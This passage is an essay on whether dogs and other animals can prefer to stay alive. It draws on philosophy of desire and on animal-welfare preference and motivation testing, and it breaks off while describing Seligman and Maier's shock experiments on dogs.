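# Does a dog prefer to stay alive? Inferring it from behaviour, and the value of animals' existence

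## What would it mean for a dog to prefer staying alive?

To prefer staying alive, a dog would have to want its own life to continue. This differs from wanting food, safety or company, even though an animal that gets all of these will usually stay alive. Whether an animal has this preference is especially hard to determine. Dogs make a good test case because people breed them, live with them, watch them closely and often decide when they die.

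When a dog slips into a flooded river and struggles out, its owner might say that it wanted to live. This could mean only that the dog acted in ways that kept it alive, which is true of nearly every dog that gets itself out of a river. It could also mean that the dog felt a strong urge to escape something cold and frightening. A much more ambitious claim is that the dog wanted its own life to continue, as a person might after a bad diagnosis. Or the owner may mean that continuing to live was good for the dog, whatever it thought or felt. The last three claims need more evidence than the first, and each needs a different kind.

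### What the owner might mean

A choice-based preference is one that an observer infers from what an animal picks or works for, without any claim about what it feels or thinks. If you put down two bowls every morning and the dog keeps eating from the same one for a week or two, you have found a choice-based preference. The dog in the river has one for the bank over the water. Researchers can measure such preferences by experiment, and economists favour them in theories of human welfare for much the same reason. But Heathwood (2019) points out in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* that a theory's making welfare easy to measure is no sign that the theory is true.

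Heathwood's paper is about people, and it turns on two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, whatever we do voluntarily is what we wanted to do. In the other sense, to want something is to find it attractive, and here a person can do a thing without wanting to do it at all. Heathwood borrows an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling: a man who longs for a walk in the fresh air gets a note from a depressed acquaintance and, with a sinking heart, goes to sit with him instead. He chose the visit, but it was the walk that attracted him. A dog that holds a "stay" while a rabbit crosses the lawn is in something like his position. Its choice is to stay put, and the thing tugging at it is the rabbit. (The case isn't perfectly clean, since the dog may also feel something about the biscuit it expects.)

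That tug is a felt desire, a conscious pull towards something or push away from it. A dog has one when it whines at the door as a familiar car pulls in, or tries to get under the bed in a thunderstorm. How strongly a desire is felt can differ greatly from how strongly it would guide choice, even where survival is at stake. Heathwood discusses a case of Fred Feldman's in which a woman called Lois, looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum, overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by one. Going by what she would choose or pay, her desire not to be eaten is one of the strongest she forms all day, yet she feels nothing because she knows she is in no danger. The dog in the river may be in the opposite position, feeling a great deal without any thought about survival.

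All this assumes that dogs feel anything. Descartes held that animals are automata, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* describes two later arguments for doubting that animals feel. Peter Harrison argued in 1991 that pain behaviour does not establish pain, since amoebas show it and a programmer could easily make a robot show it. Peter Carruthers argued at about the same time that conscious experience requires the capacity for thoughts about one's own thoughts, and that we have no reason to think animals have this capacity. However, Faria (2022) reports in *Moral Considerability* a scientific consensus that vertebrates are sentient, meaning that they have conscious experiences that feel good or bad. It is therefore a reasonable working assumption that dogs have conscious feelings, though this leaves open what those feelings are about.

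A belief-like preference is a judgement that one thing is better than another. A dog that leaves its kibble and sits by the oven may be judging that chicken is better and worth the wait, though a felt desire for chicken would explain the sitting just as well. A preference for staying alive would require a much larger judgement, that it is better for the dog's own life to continue than to stop. People do make judgements on this scale, and Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) discusses theories on which a life goes well when the person living it judges that it is going well. To make such a judgement, a dog would presumably need some idea of its life as a thing that can continue or end. *Concerning Cattle*, a review of the evidence on cognition in domestic cattle, concludes that they experience pain and desire but not self-consciousness. An animal like that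 could have many felt desires without having any preference about its own life.

On a less demanding view, feeling bad about something already counts as judging it to be bad. A dog frightened of water would then have a belief-like preference, but its judgement would be about the water, not about staying alive.

The last reading of the owner's remark is about the dog's interest. By Faria's definition, which matches how most writers on animal ethics use the term, an animal has an interest in whatever contributes to its well-being. This doesn't depend on what the animal wants. A dog has an interest in the rabies vaccination it struggles against, and in not getting the chocolate it begs for. Preference and interest are still connected. In *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan (2004) ties the quality of an animal's life to the satisfaction of those preferences that it is in the animal's interest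 to have satisfied, which allows that some preferences are better left unsatisfied.

The organisation Animal Ethics argues that a dog can have an interest in living without wanting to live, since an animal has to be alive to go on enjoying things. Bradley, in *Is Death Bad for a Cow?*, argues more generally that something can be bad for an individual who has no idea why it is bad, and points out that the opposite view would make death no misfortune for a toddler. Other philosophers hold that death harms only those with the right kind of desire. An individual can also lack an interest in living longer. Faria gives the case of someone who faces 24 hours of excruciating suffering and will then die regardless. An earlier death would not be bad for that individual, even if they fought hard against it.

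### Wanting to live, a life worth living, and coming to exist

People who discuss whether an animal "wants to live" often confuse three questions that have to be answered separately: whether the dog wants to go on living, whether its life is worth living for the dog itself, and whether it was good that the dog came to exist.

The phrase "a life worth living" entered farm animal policy through a report by the Farm Animal Welfare Council, a British advisory body. Yeates (2011), in *Is 'a life worth living' a concept worth having?*, explains it in terms of an animal's experiences and quality of life. A life worth living is, on balance, above the neutral point, the level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one living it. A dog's life can be good for the dog, even excellent, without the dog ever having judged it as a whole.

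An old dog with bone cancer growls at the vet, eats when it can and struggles to its feet to go outside. Even if it does want to go on living, its remaining weeks may hold far more pain than anything else, so that the rest of its life is not worth living to it. A healthy ten-week-old puppy has very probably never had a thought about its future, yet its life is going very well.

A puppy from a puppy mill, a business that breeds dogs in bulk in poor conditions, illustrates the question about coming to exist. A kind family buys it at eight weeks, and it has twelve happy years. Its life was plainly worth living to it. Whether it was good that it came to exist also depends on what happened to its mother, who may have spent years in a cage producing litters, and on whether the family's money paid for the next litter. Even if the mother had not suffered, a puzzle would remain, because a puppy that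 was never bred would not have missed anything, and philosophers disagree about whether creating a happy animal does any good.

Arguments about meat often confuse the three. Temple Grandin, an animal scientist known for work on more humane slaughter, has said of beef cattle that "None of these cattle would have existed if we hadn't bred them" (quoted on the Oxford University Press blog), and that people therefore owe them a decent life and a painless death. Her first remark is about coming to exist, and the decent life is about whether that existence is worth having. She doesn't mention here whether the cattle want to go on living, and a reader who takes the first remark as permission to kill them needs a separate argument for that.

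### From the riverbank to a moral conclusion

Getting from the dog's paddling to a claim about how people ought to treat dogs takes three inferences, each of which can fail separately. The first goes from the behaviour to a motive, the second from the motive to a preference about life, and the third from that preference to the moral claim.

Two cases show how hard it is to infer from a dog's behaviour that it prefers to stay alive. The Los Angeles Fire Department's *Three Rescues in the LA River* (2022) describes a large German shepherd mix that fast water was carrying downstream. When a rescuer from the department's air unit got hold of the dog, it was "scared and in panic mode" and fought free. It kept fighting and evading people until a team on foot surrounded it in the shallows and lassoed it. For much of that time, its behaviour made its survival less likely. This fits fear very well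 but doesn't quite rule out a wish to live, since a dog that mistook its rescuer for an attacker might fight to survive. The other dog, Rylee, went overboard in Lake Michigan, swam more than six miles and walked over twelve more through woods. Michigan Public's *Dog lost overboard in Lake Michigan swims and walks for miles* (2016) cites *Time* magazine's explanation that a dog that travels a great distance home is probably trying to get back to its owner. If so, Rylee wanted to reach her family, and staying alive was a by-product.

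An observer who sees a dog save itself and infers a will to survive is relying on a theory of motivation, usually without noticing. *What do animals want*, a paper on animal welfare science, warns that unstated models of this kind shape which questions researchers pursue and so limit what they can learn from the animals.

Even if a dog is clearly acting from fear of the water, we still have to infer a preference for being alive from a fear of something that happens to be deadly. The gap is easy to miss because drinking, eating and fleeing all keep an animal alive, but a thirsty dog drinks because it wants water. Bradley is more willing than many philosophers to make this inference. In a story on the website of the campaign group PETA, a cow jumped a fence on the way to the slaughterhouse and ran a long way. Bradley finds it reasonable to explain the escape by a wish to live, while granting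 that behaviour is only prima facie evidence of desire. This view draws on Mary Midgley, who held that because humans and other animals have so much in common, anyone who denies that animals have the mental states humans have must give reasons. That is a good argument that cows feel fear, but a weaker one that they prefer to go on living, because it is doubtful whether cows, like people, have an idea of their own life as something that can continue or stop.

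Even if a dog does prefer to stay alive, a moral conclusion still needs a premise about why preferences matter, and satisfying a preference doesn't always benefit the one who has it. Heathwood discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which someone is given an addictive drug and a lifetime's supply of it. The addict wakes every day with an intense desire for an injection and satisfies it at once, but gets neither pleasure nor pain from it. Few people would say that the drug has improved the addict's life. Heathwood's solution is to count only desires that involve genuine attraction. On that view, satisfying a bare disposition to avoid death would not in itself benefit a dog. The dog would benefit only from getting the things it is drawn to, such as its walks and time with its people.

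Some arguments reach a moral conclusion without relying on the chain. One is based on the dog's interest in living. Another is Regan's argument that every mentally normal mammal of a year or more has an equal right to respectful treatment, whatever the quality of its life. So showing that dogs have no preference for continued life would not by itself show that killing them is harmless or permissible.

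The answer matters because people decide for animals when to end a sick pet's life, whether to kill a healthy animal for food and whether to breed another. If an animal prefers to go on living, people could weigh that preference in their decisions. *Humane endings*, a guidance page from the American Veterinary Medical Association, describes owners working with a vet to decide when to end a pet's life. Arathoon and Van Patter, in *Veterinary ethics and companion animal euthanasia*, ask what good experiences the animal could still have and how anyone can make the decision for another being. *The Ethics of Killing Animals* (2015) describes a version of "humane omnivorism" on which causing an animal a small amount of suffering is worse than killing it, even when death deprives the animal of many good years. This view is much easier to accept if the animal has no wish to go on living.

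## How do researchers measure what an animal wants?

The preferences animals show through their choices are the easiest kind of wanting to measure. Scientists have run experiments on these preferences since the early 1970s, mostly to settle arguments about how to house farm animals. The best-developed methods therefore come from work on hens, pigs and mink.

The idea of letting animals show what they prefer owes something to a group of African buffalo that refused to settle in Nairobi National Park after a spell in pens in Kenya in 1964. Towards nightfall they went back to where people lived and tried to get into the paddocks, and one tried to walk through the French windows of an office. W. H. Thorpe, an ethologist on a British committee on intensive farming, argued that because these buffalo had experienced both ways of living, people could fairly "ask" them which they preferred. Fraser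 and Matthews (1997) open *Preference and Motivation Testing*, a review of the experiments that followed, with this story.

### Choosing between two things

In the simplest test, an animal gets two options and the researcher records which it takes or how long it spends with each. Thorpe's committee had criticised "chicken wire", a fine hexagonal netting, as a cage floor, saying that a hen's foot grips it badly, and had recommended a heavy rectangular mesh. Hughes and Black (1973) compared floor materials in pairs by putting hens in cages with a different floor in each half and measuring how long the birds stood on each. The hens had no strong likes or dislikes, but they slightly favoured the chicken wire.

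The way researchers set up a choice can change which option an animal seems to prefer. Dawkins (1977), in *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, found no preference between a battery cage and a large pen when hens could move freely between the two. When each turn in a T-shaped maze committed a hen to five minutes in either a cage or an outdoor run, the hens tended to choose the run. The alternative to the cage had also changed, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Fraser and Matthews describe two studies with more sharply conflicting results on how wide a stall sows prefer for giving birth. One found that sows used the narrowest stall most, and the other found a very strong preference for the widest. In the first study, the stalls were open at both ends, so a narrow one gave more cover and a sow could walk straight through it. In the second, she had to back out of the stall.

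### Ranking several things: tests with dogs

To rank more than two things, researchers present every possible pair, which for six items means fifteen pairs, and count how often the animal picks each item. In the most recent of the dog studies, *Efficacy of Edible and Leisure Reinforcers with Domestic Dogs* (2023), Lazaro, Winter and colleagues ranked six foods and, separately, six toys for each of ten pet dogs. The owners had not fed the dogs for at least four hours. Every dog first ate a piece of each food and spent about ten seconds with each toy, so it knew what it was choosing between. Five dogs ranked a hard dog treat first, two a piece of hot dog, two a soft treat and one a carrot.

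A ranking shows the order of a dog's preferences but not how far apart they are, so the researchers then measured how much each dog would work for a reward. The dog had to touch its nose to the experimenter's fist once for the first reward, twice for the second, three times for the third and so on, until it gave up. Nine of the ten dogs worked more for their favourite food than for their favourite toy, and for seven of them the difference was statistically significant. Troy, the eight-year-old German shepherd who liked carrot, worked slightly more for a ball.

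Earlier studies summarised by Lazaro and colleagues fit this pattern. Cameron and colleagues (2019) found that eight dogs ran faster down a five-metre runway for the food they had ranked highest. Vicars and colleagues (2014) found that eight dogs did more nose touches for highly ranked foods than for low-ranked ones. Feuerbacher and Wynne (2012) compared food with human contact, and the results favoured food.

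These experiments measure how much a dog wants one more helping of something, given everything else it already has, but they can't measure how much it would mind losing the thing altogether. The dogs in the 2023 study had gone without food but not necessarily without play, and each touch earned them one small cube of food or about ten seconds with a toy. The results therefore don't show that dogs care more about sausage than about people.

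### Raising the price

In a consumer demand test, the researcher makes a resource take more effort or time to get and measures how much the animal still uses it. Dawkins brought the approach to animal welfare in 1983. In one experiment, she trained hens to choose between a cage with litter for dustbathing and a cage with food, after zero, three or twelve hours without food. The hens wanted the litter about as much as they wanted food after three hours without eating. In another, hens could reach food and litter for only eight, four or two hours a day. With eight hours they spent a good deal of time in the litter, but with two they spent less time there so they could eat. Dawkins saw no sign that litter was a necessity for them, though she regarded the results as preliminary.

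Economists have a measure for this, the price elasticity of demand. Researchers who test animals usually calculate it as the slope of a line on a graph with logarithmic scales:

elasticity = ln(new visits ÷ old visits) ÷ ln(new price ÷ old price)

Suppose an animal visits resources A and B 100 times a day each, through separate doors, and the researcher then doubles the weight of both doors.

| | Visits at the old price | Visits at double the price | Total work, with 100 as the old level | Elasticity |
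|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource A | 100 | 90 | 180 | ln 0.9 ÷ ln 2 = −0.15 |
| Resource B | 100 | 40 | 80 | ln 0.4 ÷ ln 2 = −1.32 |

The animal uses A almost as much as before, although this takes 80% more work. Researchers call demand like this inelastic and treat A as a necessity. For B, the animal does less work in total than before, so demand is elastic and B looks like a luxury. The usual dividing line is an elasticity of −1, where doubling the work per visit halves the visits and leaves total work the same. Dawkins (1990) concluded in *From an animal's point of view* that keeping an animal from something for which its demand is inelastic is very likely to make it suffer.

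Matthews and Ladewig (1994) had pigs press a nose-plate for rewards and raised the number of presses needed for each reward from 1 to 30. As the number rose, the pigs pressed more for food and got about as much as before. They did not press enough to keep up their contact with another pig, and got less of it.

Elasticity doesn't show how much an animal uses a resource. An animal that cut its visits from ten to nine would also score −0.15, though it used the resource a tenth as much as one that went from 100 to 90. Elasticity also depends on what the animal visits the resource to do. De Jong, Wolthuis-Fillerup and van Reenen, in *Strength of preference for dustbathing and foraging substrates in laying hens*, tested twelve hens that could push through weighted doors into pens floored with peat moss, sand, wood shavings or bare wire. When every visit was counted, the elasticity was −0.97 for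 peat and −1.29 for wire, which was not a significant difference. When only the visits on which a hen dustbathed in peat were counted, it was −0.36, closer to zero than the −0.88 that other researchers had found for food. De Jong and colleagues also say that some hens may have been working for extra space or to explore.

A demand curve makes sense only for something an animal can get repeatedly in small amounts. Olsson, Keeling and McAdie (2002), in *The Push-Door for Measuring Motivation in Hens*, point out that a nest doesn't qualify because a hen needs the whole of it until she has laid her egg. For such goods, researchers look for the most effort the animal will make, which corresponds to what economists call the reservation price. They make a door harder to open, step by step, until the animal stops going through. Duncan and Kite used a weighted swing door with hens in 1987, and Duncan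 and Hughes then used a push-door to measure how much hens want a nest box. In a later study, *Pekin ducks are motivated to lay in their preferred nest substrate*, researchers let ducks freely enter a less preferred nest and added weight to the door of the preferred one in steps of 20% of the duck's body weight, up to 120%.

Olsson and colleagues tested the method on eight hens, with food behind the door. After 24 hours without food, the typical hen pushed through the door at 100% of the greatest resistance she had managed in training. This fell to 62.5% after 12 hours and 12.5% with no fasting. So the greatest resistance a hen will push through does rise with how much she wants something. It can also fall after a failure, because hens that had once failed to open the door tried less hard afterwards.

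### Swimming water for mink

The best-known experiment of this kind is reported in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough, *Nature*, 2001). The researchers housed eight male and eight female mink individually, each in an ordinary farm cage with access to seven extra compartments. One led to a pool of water 20 centimetres deep. Five others held, respectively, a raised platform, a nest of hay, a plastic tunnel, toys such as tennis balls, and objects that the researchers changed every day, such as traffic cones. The last was empty, to show how hard the mink would work for extra space alone. The doors to the compartments had no weight on them at first, and the researchers added a quarter of a kilogram each week, up to 1.25 kilograms.

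The pool ranked first on all four measures: total work, the heaviest weight pushed, elasticity, and consumer surplus, which is the area under the demand curve. The margin wasn't always large. Science News' *Consumer survey* reported that the mink pushed 17% more weight in total for the pool than for the hay nest, their second choice.

The researchers then shut fourteen of the mink out of one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. Cortisol rose by 50.0% when the mink couldn't reach food and by 33.8% when they couldn't reach the pool, but didn't rise when they lost the hay nest or the empty compartment. This is good evidence that the mink minded losing the pool, because two quite different methods led to the same conclusion. It isn't conclusive, because cortisol also helps to fuel activity, and the mink whose cortisol rose most without the pool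 also became the most active. These mink had also had weeks to get used to the pool, so the result doesn't show that a mink that has never had one is distressed without it, though these mink did take to the water after a lifetime in farm cages.

### Where the results can mislead

An animal can choose only among the options it is offered. In *What do animals want*, Becca Franks notes that preferences can reverse when the options change: an animal may prefer A to B, but prefer B when C is also available. Franks adds that if researchers ask only questions that existing housing could accommodate, nobody investigates whether animals want to leave captivity.

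Preferences also depend on experience. Fraser and Matthews describe sows that had always lived on concrete and at first strongly preferred it to metal and plastic floors. That preference faded over several weeks with all three. Dawkins found that hens from cages tended at first to choose a cage over the outdoor run, but a few minutes in the run was enough to change this.

What an animal wants also depends on how it is faring. Franks cites experiments from the 1960s in which rats were highly motivated to get opioids, and later ones in which rats living with other rats in large, varied enclosures avoided the drugs. Most animals readily work for sugar water, but pigs and horses in a poor state do not, and researchers use this loss of interest as a test of mood. So what an animal wants may reflect its living conditions more than what would be good for it. For example, a dog in a bare kennel that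 is desperate for its ball may need a better life more than the ball.

An animal's choices can be short-sighted. Duncan's example is the trap-nest, which a hen can enter to lay but can't leave until someone lets her out. She sometimes waits for hours without food, water or company. Hens keep using these nests, but they may still mind being shut in. A hen about to lay may be acting only on what she wants at that moment.

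Animals do not always choose what is in their interest. Monckton, van Staaveren and colleagues (2020), in *Are Turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo) Motivated to Avoid Excreta-Soiled Substrate?*, tested 24 turkeys, all of which pushed a door weighted at 40% of their body weight to reach feed. The birds worked no harder for fresh wood shavings than for soiled ones, although damp, dirty litter can cause painful foot sores and more than half of the birds had signs of them by the last week.

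Asher, Kirkden and Bateson (2009), in *An empirical investigation of two assumptions of motivation testing in captive starlings*, examined two assumptions behind the economic analogy. The first was that an animal has a fixed budget of energy to spend, as a shopper has a fixed amount of money. The second was that demand falls as the effort required rises, whatever order the effort levels come in. Sixteen wild-caught starlings pushed through a door held shut by a magnet to reach either a tray of turf or leafy cover. The researchers tested each bird at five door strengths in random order, once with unlimited food and once on rations that kept it at about 90% of its normal weight.

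Hungry birds worked harder for both turf and cover, although they should have worked less if energy acted as their budget. Asher and colleagues suggest that hunger may have made the birds more active or more willing to take risks, or that they remembered finding mealworms behind the door in training. Either way, hunger changed what the birds wanted as well as how much energy they had available, so the idea of a fixed energy budget may not be useful here. The other assumption held up better. The effort required affected demand more than anything else, though the number of visits also depended on when each level of effort came in the sequence and how much it had increased since the day before. Small, steady increases are therefore safer than large ones.

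### Wanting and liking

All of these tests measure how strongly an animal wants something, which is separate from whether it likes the thing once it has it. In *Using economic techniques to assess what animals value*, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough state the assumption that connects the two: if feelings drive behaviour in animals as they do in people, measuring what animals prefer will reveal what gives them pleasure.

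This is often true, but wanting and liking can occur separately. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson reported in 1998 that rats with almost no dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, would not eat even with food in front of them. When the researchers put sugar solution into the rats' mouths, they still licked as healthy rats do. They seemed to like the sugar but no longer to want it. Addiction can produce wanting without liking, as in Parfit's addict. A dog that chases the dot from a laser pointer to exhaustion may also want the chase without liking it.

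Even when an animal does feel something, how hard it works may not show whether it is seeking pleasure or trying to end a discomfort. In *Working for a dustbath*, Widowski and Duncan (2000) compared how much weight hens would push to reach peat moss when they had been living without a dustbath and when they already had one. If dustbathing only relieves a build-up of frustration, hens that already have a dustbath should have little reason to push. Of the ten hens that opened the door, six pushed more weight when deprived, three pushed more when not deprived, and one pushed the same. The hens pushed an average of 860 grams when deprived and 682.5 grams when not, but the difference fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Hens that already had a dustbath still worked to reach another, so relief can't be the only motive.

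### Why staying alive cannot be one of the options

Researchers can't settle whether a dog prefers to go on living by adding life and death to the list of options. A choice test works only if the animal has experienced the options, can connect each one with what it did to get it, and can then choose again. Thorpe thought it fair to "ask" the buffalo because they had lived both in pens and in the wild. The dogs in the 2023 study sampled every food and toy, and de Jong's hens spent a week on each new floor before the test. A hen that chooses one nest can choose again when she lays the next day.

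Death meets none of these conditions. Suppose the left arm of a T-shaped maze killed a dog painlessly and without warning. A dog that turned left would die before it could learn anything from the choice, and a dog that turned right wouldn't have found out what the left arm does. No dog's choice could therefore depend on having compared being alive with being dead. If most dogs turned right, something else would have to explain it, such as a smell, a noise or a habit of turning right.

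Researchers could use a stand-in for death, but the results would be about the stand-in. A dog that wakes from an anaesthetic may afterwards avoid the room where it was given, but that would show that the dog disliked the needle or the grogginess. Conditioned place preference has the same limitation. In this method, an animal learns to associate a place with an experience, and researchers later measure how much time it spends there. It suits animals with little practice at choosing, but they still have to survive the experience to be tested. A dog might also avoid a place where it had watched another dog die. To treat that as a preference for its own continued life, we would need to know that it understood what had happened and that the same could happen to it.

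Making a dog work harder to survive also wouldn't show whether it prefers to stay alive. Suppose a dog has to press a lever more and more times for each meal, until it is pressing for most of the day. Its demand for food would be almost perfectly inelastic, but hunger alone would explain that. Tests in which an animal must risk meeting a predator to get food have a similar problem, because the animal may be responding only to the danger.

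Franks warns that animals can seem to want some things more just because those things are easier to test, and that leaving something out of an experiment in effect gives it a value of zero. No choice test can offer continued life, so we can't conclude from these tests that dogs don't want it.

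## Does escaping danger show that an animal wants to live?

No choice test can offer an animal its own continued life, so people who believe that animals want to live usually point to escapes instead. PETA claims that "cows value their lives and don't want to die", and its example of a cow that jumped a fence and ended up in a sanctuary seems to support this. Bradley finds the basis for the general claim unclear, but relies on Midgley's argument about the burden of proof to accept a wish to live as a reasonable explanation for this one cow's escape.

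That argument is little help in deciding whether the cow felt fear or a wish to live, because people have both. In a sudden emergency, fear usually comes first. Someone who leaps out of the way of a bus is back on the pavement before thinking about death. If we imagine a person in the cow's place, among strangers and unfamiliar noises and smells, we can explain the escape by fear at least as easily as by a wish to live. The cow may also have been getting away from something that hurt, or trying to rejoin other cattle. It could have had any of these motives without knowing what a slaughterhouse is for.

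Some writers have tried to meet Midgley's burden of proof. *Concerning Cattle* denies that cattle are self-conscious and rejects the objection that a lack of evidence for self-consciousness tells us nothing. In *Eating animals the nice way*, McMahan (2008) holds that animals are self-conscious to a rudimentary degree at most, and so can't care about anything beyond the immediate future. A cow with no concern for the more distant future could still strongly want to get to the other side of a fence.

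The opposite mistake is refusing to see human traits in other animals, which the primatologist Frans de Waal calls "anthropodenial". Hediger (2018) takes up the term in *Animal suicide and "anthropodenial"*. But explaining the cow's jump as terror doesn't make this mistake, because terror is a human trait too.

### How much one escape can tell us

An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely on the first than on the second. A dog that wants to live is presumably also frightened of a charging bull, and a dog that is merely frightened will run from it almost as reliably. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a dog that wants to live flees with probability 0.99 and a merely frightened dog with probability 0.98. Suppose too that before seeing anything we think the two explanations equally likely. When the dog flees, the probability that it wants to live becomes

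(0.5 × 0.99) ÷ (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.5025

or about 50.25%. We have learned almost nothing, even though the dog did exactly what a dog that wants to live would do.

Watching more escapes doesn't help much. On these figures, it would take 217 independent escapes to raise our confidence that a dog wants to live from 50% to 90%, and a dog's escapes aren't independent. If fear explains one, it probably explains the others too.

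What people thought beforehand matters far more. Someone who was 90% sure that dogs want to live would be about 90.1% sure after seeing one flee, and someone who started at 5% would end at about 5.05%. If Midgley's argument works, it gives us a reason to start with a high probability that the cow wants to live, and the jump over the fence adds very little.

We also hear about the cow because it jumped. Most cattle walk into the slaughterhouse. If jumping were good evidence that a cow wants to live, walking in should count as evidence that it doesn't. But we shouldn't count it that way, because a cow that doesn't know where it is going has no reason to jump, however much it wants to live.

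To separate the two explanations, we need an act that a wish to live makes likely and fear doesn't. An animal might avoid something deadly that neither hurts nor frightens it, or put up with something painful in order to live longer. People take tablets for high blood pressure, which they can't feel, and agree to chemotherapy. A dog takes its heart tablet to get the cheese around it. To take the tablet in order to live longer, the dog would have to connect taking it, or going without it, with being alive later. Whether dogs can think about death or their own future is a separate question.

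### Avoiding a way of dying

Research on how to kill laboratory rodents humanely comes close to a test of this kind. Animal welfare researchers at the University of British Columbia put rats, which prefer the dark, in a dark compartment joined to a brightly lit one, and let a gas flow into the dark side. When the gas was carbon dioxide, every rat left for the light before it collapsed. When it was isoflurane, an anaesthetic vapour, many rats on their first exposure stayed until they collapsed. When the researchers exposed the rats again after they had recovered, nearly all left in time.

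Both gases kill rats at high enough doses, so an aversion to death can't explain why the rats treated them differently, but how the gases feel can. Carbon dioxide forms an acid on the moist lining of the nose and eyes and makes an animal feel short of breath. Isoflurane seems to feel much less unpleasant at first, though the rats evidently remembered something they disliked about it. They may have disliked the grogginess, as may the dog that avoids the room where it had an anaesthetic.

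The rats that stayed had no way of knowing that isoflurane could kill them, so staying doesn't show that they wouldn't have minded dying. The rats that left the carbon dioxide didn't know it could kill them either, which limits what we can infer from their leaving. They were getting away from a horrible feeling, and would have had the same reason to leave if the gas had been harmless.

A dog that fights the vet's needle may be lying with its head in its owner's lap ten minutes after a sedative, while the vet gives the injection that kills it. Neither its struggling nor its later calm expresses a choice between living and dying. How the dog dies still matters a great deal to it, because suffocation is terrible for an animal whether or not it has any idea of death.

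### Trading food against danger

A more sophisticated argument starts from the risks animals take. A mouse that crosses open ground for a seed accepts a small risk of being killed by an owl. If we could measure how much food it takes to make the mouse accept that risk, we would seem to have measured how much the mouse values its own life.

Brown (1988), in *Patch use as an indicator of habitat preference, predation risk, and competition*, gave four species of seed-eating rodent in Arizona aluminium trays, each holding three grams of millet seed mixed into three litres of sifted soil. As an animal digs, the seeds thin out and it finds fewer per minute, until it leaves. Its footprints show which species it was, and the seeds left behind show the density at which it stopped, which ecologists call the giving-up density. This density differed consistently between species, and between trays under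 bushes and trays in the open.

Brown's theory is that an animal foraging as well as it could would leave a tray when

harvest rate = energy cost + predation cost + missed opportunity cost

The energy cost is what the digging uses up, the missed opportunity cost is what the animal could be gaining by doing something else, and the predation cost is the danger of being there, expressed in food. To take some made-up figures, suppose digging costs a gerbil the equivalent of two seeds a minute and it is passing up one seed's worth of other activity. If the danger costs it one seed a minute under a bush and five in the open, it should leave the bush tray when it is finding four seeds a minute and the open tray when it is finding eight. If harvest rate is proportional to the density of seeds, it leaves twice as many in the open. (Real animals also respond to danger by looking up more often, which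 slows their feeding, and Brown (1999) shows how to distinguish this from leaving sooner.)

So the predation cost does look like a price on risk. What it depends on is how much the animal stands to lose by dying and how much it stands to gain by eating, and in Brown's theory both are in terms of reproduction. John McNamara and Alasdair Houston argued in 1986, in *The common currency for behavioral decisions*, that biologists can compare eating, hiding, resting and courting by asking how each affects an animal's expected number of future offspring, allowing for the state it is in. Biologists call this expected number its reproductive value. If an animal's reproductive value is V, and one more seed would raise it by a small amount v, then

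predation cost = chance of being killed per minute × (V ÷ v)

An extra minute at the tray puts V at risk, and each seed is worth v, so dividing the expected loss by v gives the number of seeds needed to make up for the danger.

Suppose two gerbils are at the same tray, each with an illustrative 1 in 10,000 chance per minute of being caught.

| | Expected future offspring (V) | Gain from one more seed (v) | V ÷ v | Predation cost |
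|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry gerbil | 4 | 0.0004 | 10,000 seeds | 1 seed a minute |
| Well-fed gerbil | 5 | 0.0001 | 50,000 seeds | 5 seeds a minute |

The well-fed gerbil should need five times as much food to accept the same risk. It has slightly more to lose, but the main difference is that an extra seed benefits it less. V ÷ v is therefore a poor measure of how much a gerbil values its own life, since the ratio rises fivefold after a good meal.

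*Patch Use by Gerbils in a Risky Environment* describes an experiment in which gerbils foraged from trays in a large outdoor aviary, sometimes with barn owls present. Some gerbils also received dishes of extra seed. The gerbils left more food in the trays when owls were present, and also when they had extra food. Those with extra food also responded more strongly to the owls on the following night. The author concluded that predation risk is a real drawback of foraging, and that the size of this drawback depends on the animal's state.

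People show something similar. Economists use the extra pay in dangerous jobs to estimate how much money people will accept for a small risk of death. Poorer workers generally accept less, but this doesn't show that they care less about being alive, since an extra hundred pounds means more to someone who is behind on the rent.

It doesn't follow that gerbils lack a wish to live, because knowing what a behaviour is for doesn't establish what produces it in the moment. Racine (2018), in *An adaptationist perspective on animal suicide*, argues for keeping these two kinds of explanation separate. Natural selection could in principle have made animals cautious by giving them a wish to live whose strength varied with their reproductive prospects. But hunger and fear can produce the same behaviour in an animal with no idea of its own life. A hungry gerbil is bolder because it is more strongly drawn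 to the food, and a full one is more easily scared off. We therefore can't tell from the trays whether a gerbil is acting on a wish to live or only on hunger and fear.

Many pet dogs are neutered, but they still run from traffic. Among their ancestors, fearful dogs left more puppies than reckless ones, and neutered dogs inherit that fear even though it can no longer help them reproduce.

### Behaviour that shortens life

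Selection usually favours staying alive, because a dead animal cannot have more young. When survival and reproduction conflict, we can see which one the animal's behaviour promotes.

During mating, the male Australian redback spider somersaults so that his abdomen lies against the female's fangs, and she often eats him. A male that she eats tends to mate for longer and father more of her young than one that survives. Since few males would live to find a second mate anyway, the somersault tends to increase the number of young a male fathers in his lifetime. Yet the same male will have avoided predators until then. It would be odd to say that he wanted to live until he mated and then stopped wanting to.

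Mikhalevich (2018), in *Animal suicide*, also describes carpenter ants that explode in battle and cover their enemies in toxic goo. A worker ant spreads its genes mainly through the relatives it protects, so selection can favour an act that kills it. We can explain the act without supposing that the ant wanted to die, and by the same reasoning we can explain why an ant runs from a flame without supposing that it wants to live.

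Dogs are far more complex than spiders or ants, so there is a better case that they have a richer inner life. But if an ant can flee without caring about survival as such, a dog's fleeing doesn't show that the dog cares about it. The evidence has to come from some other feature of dogs.

### Dogs that stopped trying

The most famous experiments on giving up, which used dogs, show why giving up does not mean that an animal has lost its wish to live. Yet it ought to mean that if escaping shows a wish to live.

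Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, divided 24 mongrels into three groups of eight. They strapped each dog in the "escape" group into a cloth hammock and gave it 64 electric shocks to the hind feet, about one every 90 seconds. The dog could end each shock by pressing a panel with its head. Dogs in the "yoked" group received shocks of the same average length, 226 seconds in all, but pressing the panel did nothing. The third group skipped this stage.

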